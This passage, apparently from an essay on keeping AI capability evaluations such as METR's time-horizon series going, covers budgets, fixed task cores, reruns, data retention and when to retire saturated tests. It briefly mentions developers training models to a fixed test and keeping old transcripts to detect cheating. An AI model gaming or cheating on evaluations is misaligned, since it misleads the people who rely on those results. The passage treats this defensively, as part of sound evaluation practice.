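A small fixed core, the three-reading version of the series, costs $2.3 million a year in this example, and the evaluator could still pay for it after a 54% budget cut. The evaluator should choose the models by a rule set in advance, such as the highest-scoring public model in each four-month period. Otherwise it will tend to measure whichever models attract attention. A core can also include judgment tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America, the newest models are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Grades that coarse show a direction but can't give a doubling time. The main weakness of any fixed core is that companies can train for it, so the evaluator should keep the tasks private and sometimes check the results against new tasks.

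**Planned overlap.** In the example, three reruns cost $600,000 and raise the chance of finding the change from 38% to 94%. Spending the same money on extra readings raises it much less. The evaluator should include the reruns in the new test's budget from the start, because they are easy to cut once the new results look exciting, and developers may withdraw the old models within a year or so.

To keep the core running through a year with no income, the evaluator would need a cash reserve of $2.3 million, or about five and a half months of its normal spending. This is realistic for some organisations. In 2025, Epoch AI raised $5.3 million more than it spent, which is slightly over a year's spending. The objection to saving is that an evaluation in 2026 may prevent more harm than one in 2028. Evaluators can save only unrestricted money. Coefficient Giving's $2.74 million grant for Epoch AI's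 public tracker of data centres protects that record well, but presumably can't be used to maintain another.

Storing raw data costs very little compared with testing, so the evaluator should keep every answer, prompt and software version. It should also keep all the human attempts, including failures, and record who made them. Earlier corrections to METR's series depended on such records, and old transcripts can help answer questions about cheating that nobody had thought to ask when the tests ran. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, so others could more easily take over if METR stopped. They would still need the private tasks, which an evaluator could arrange in advance to give to a trusted partner.

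Evaluators should decide in advance when a test will no longer be worth running, so that they aren't tempted to drop it because the results are disappointing. For example, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so evaluators learn almost nothing from running it again.

For time horizons, the width of the confidence interval is a better signal of when to retire a test than the score, because the interval widens as the tasks saturate. One possible rule is to retire a test for the strongest models once the top of the interval is more than ten times the bottom. This rule would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, two months before METR put its own warning on the chart.

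But an evaluator that waits for this signal before building a replacement will have a gap in its series. If a new task set takes a year to build and horizons grow tenfold in that time, work has to begin when the best model's horizon is a tenth of the longest horizon the test can reliably measure. For a test that becomes unreliable at 16 hours, that is 1.6 hours, which GPT-5 had passed by August 2025.
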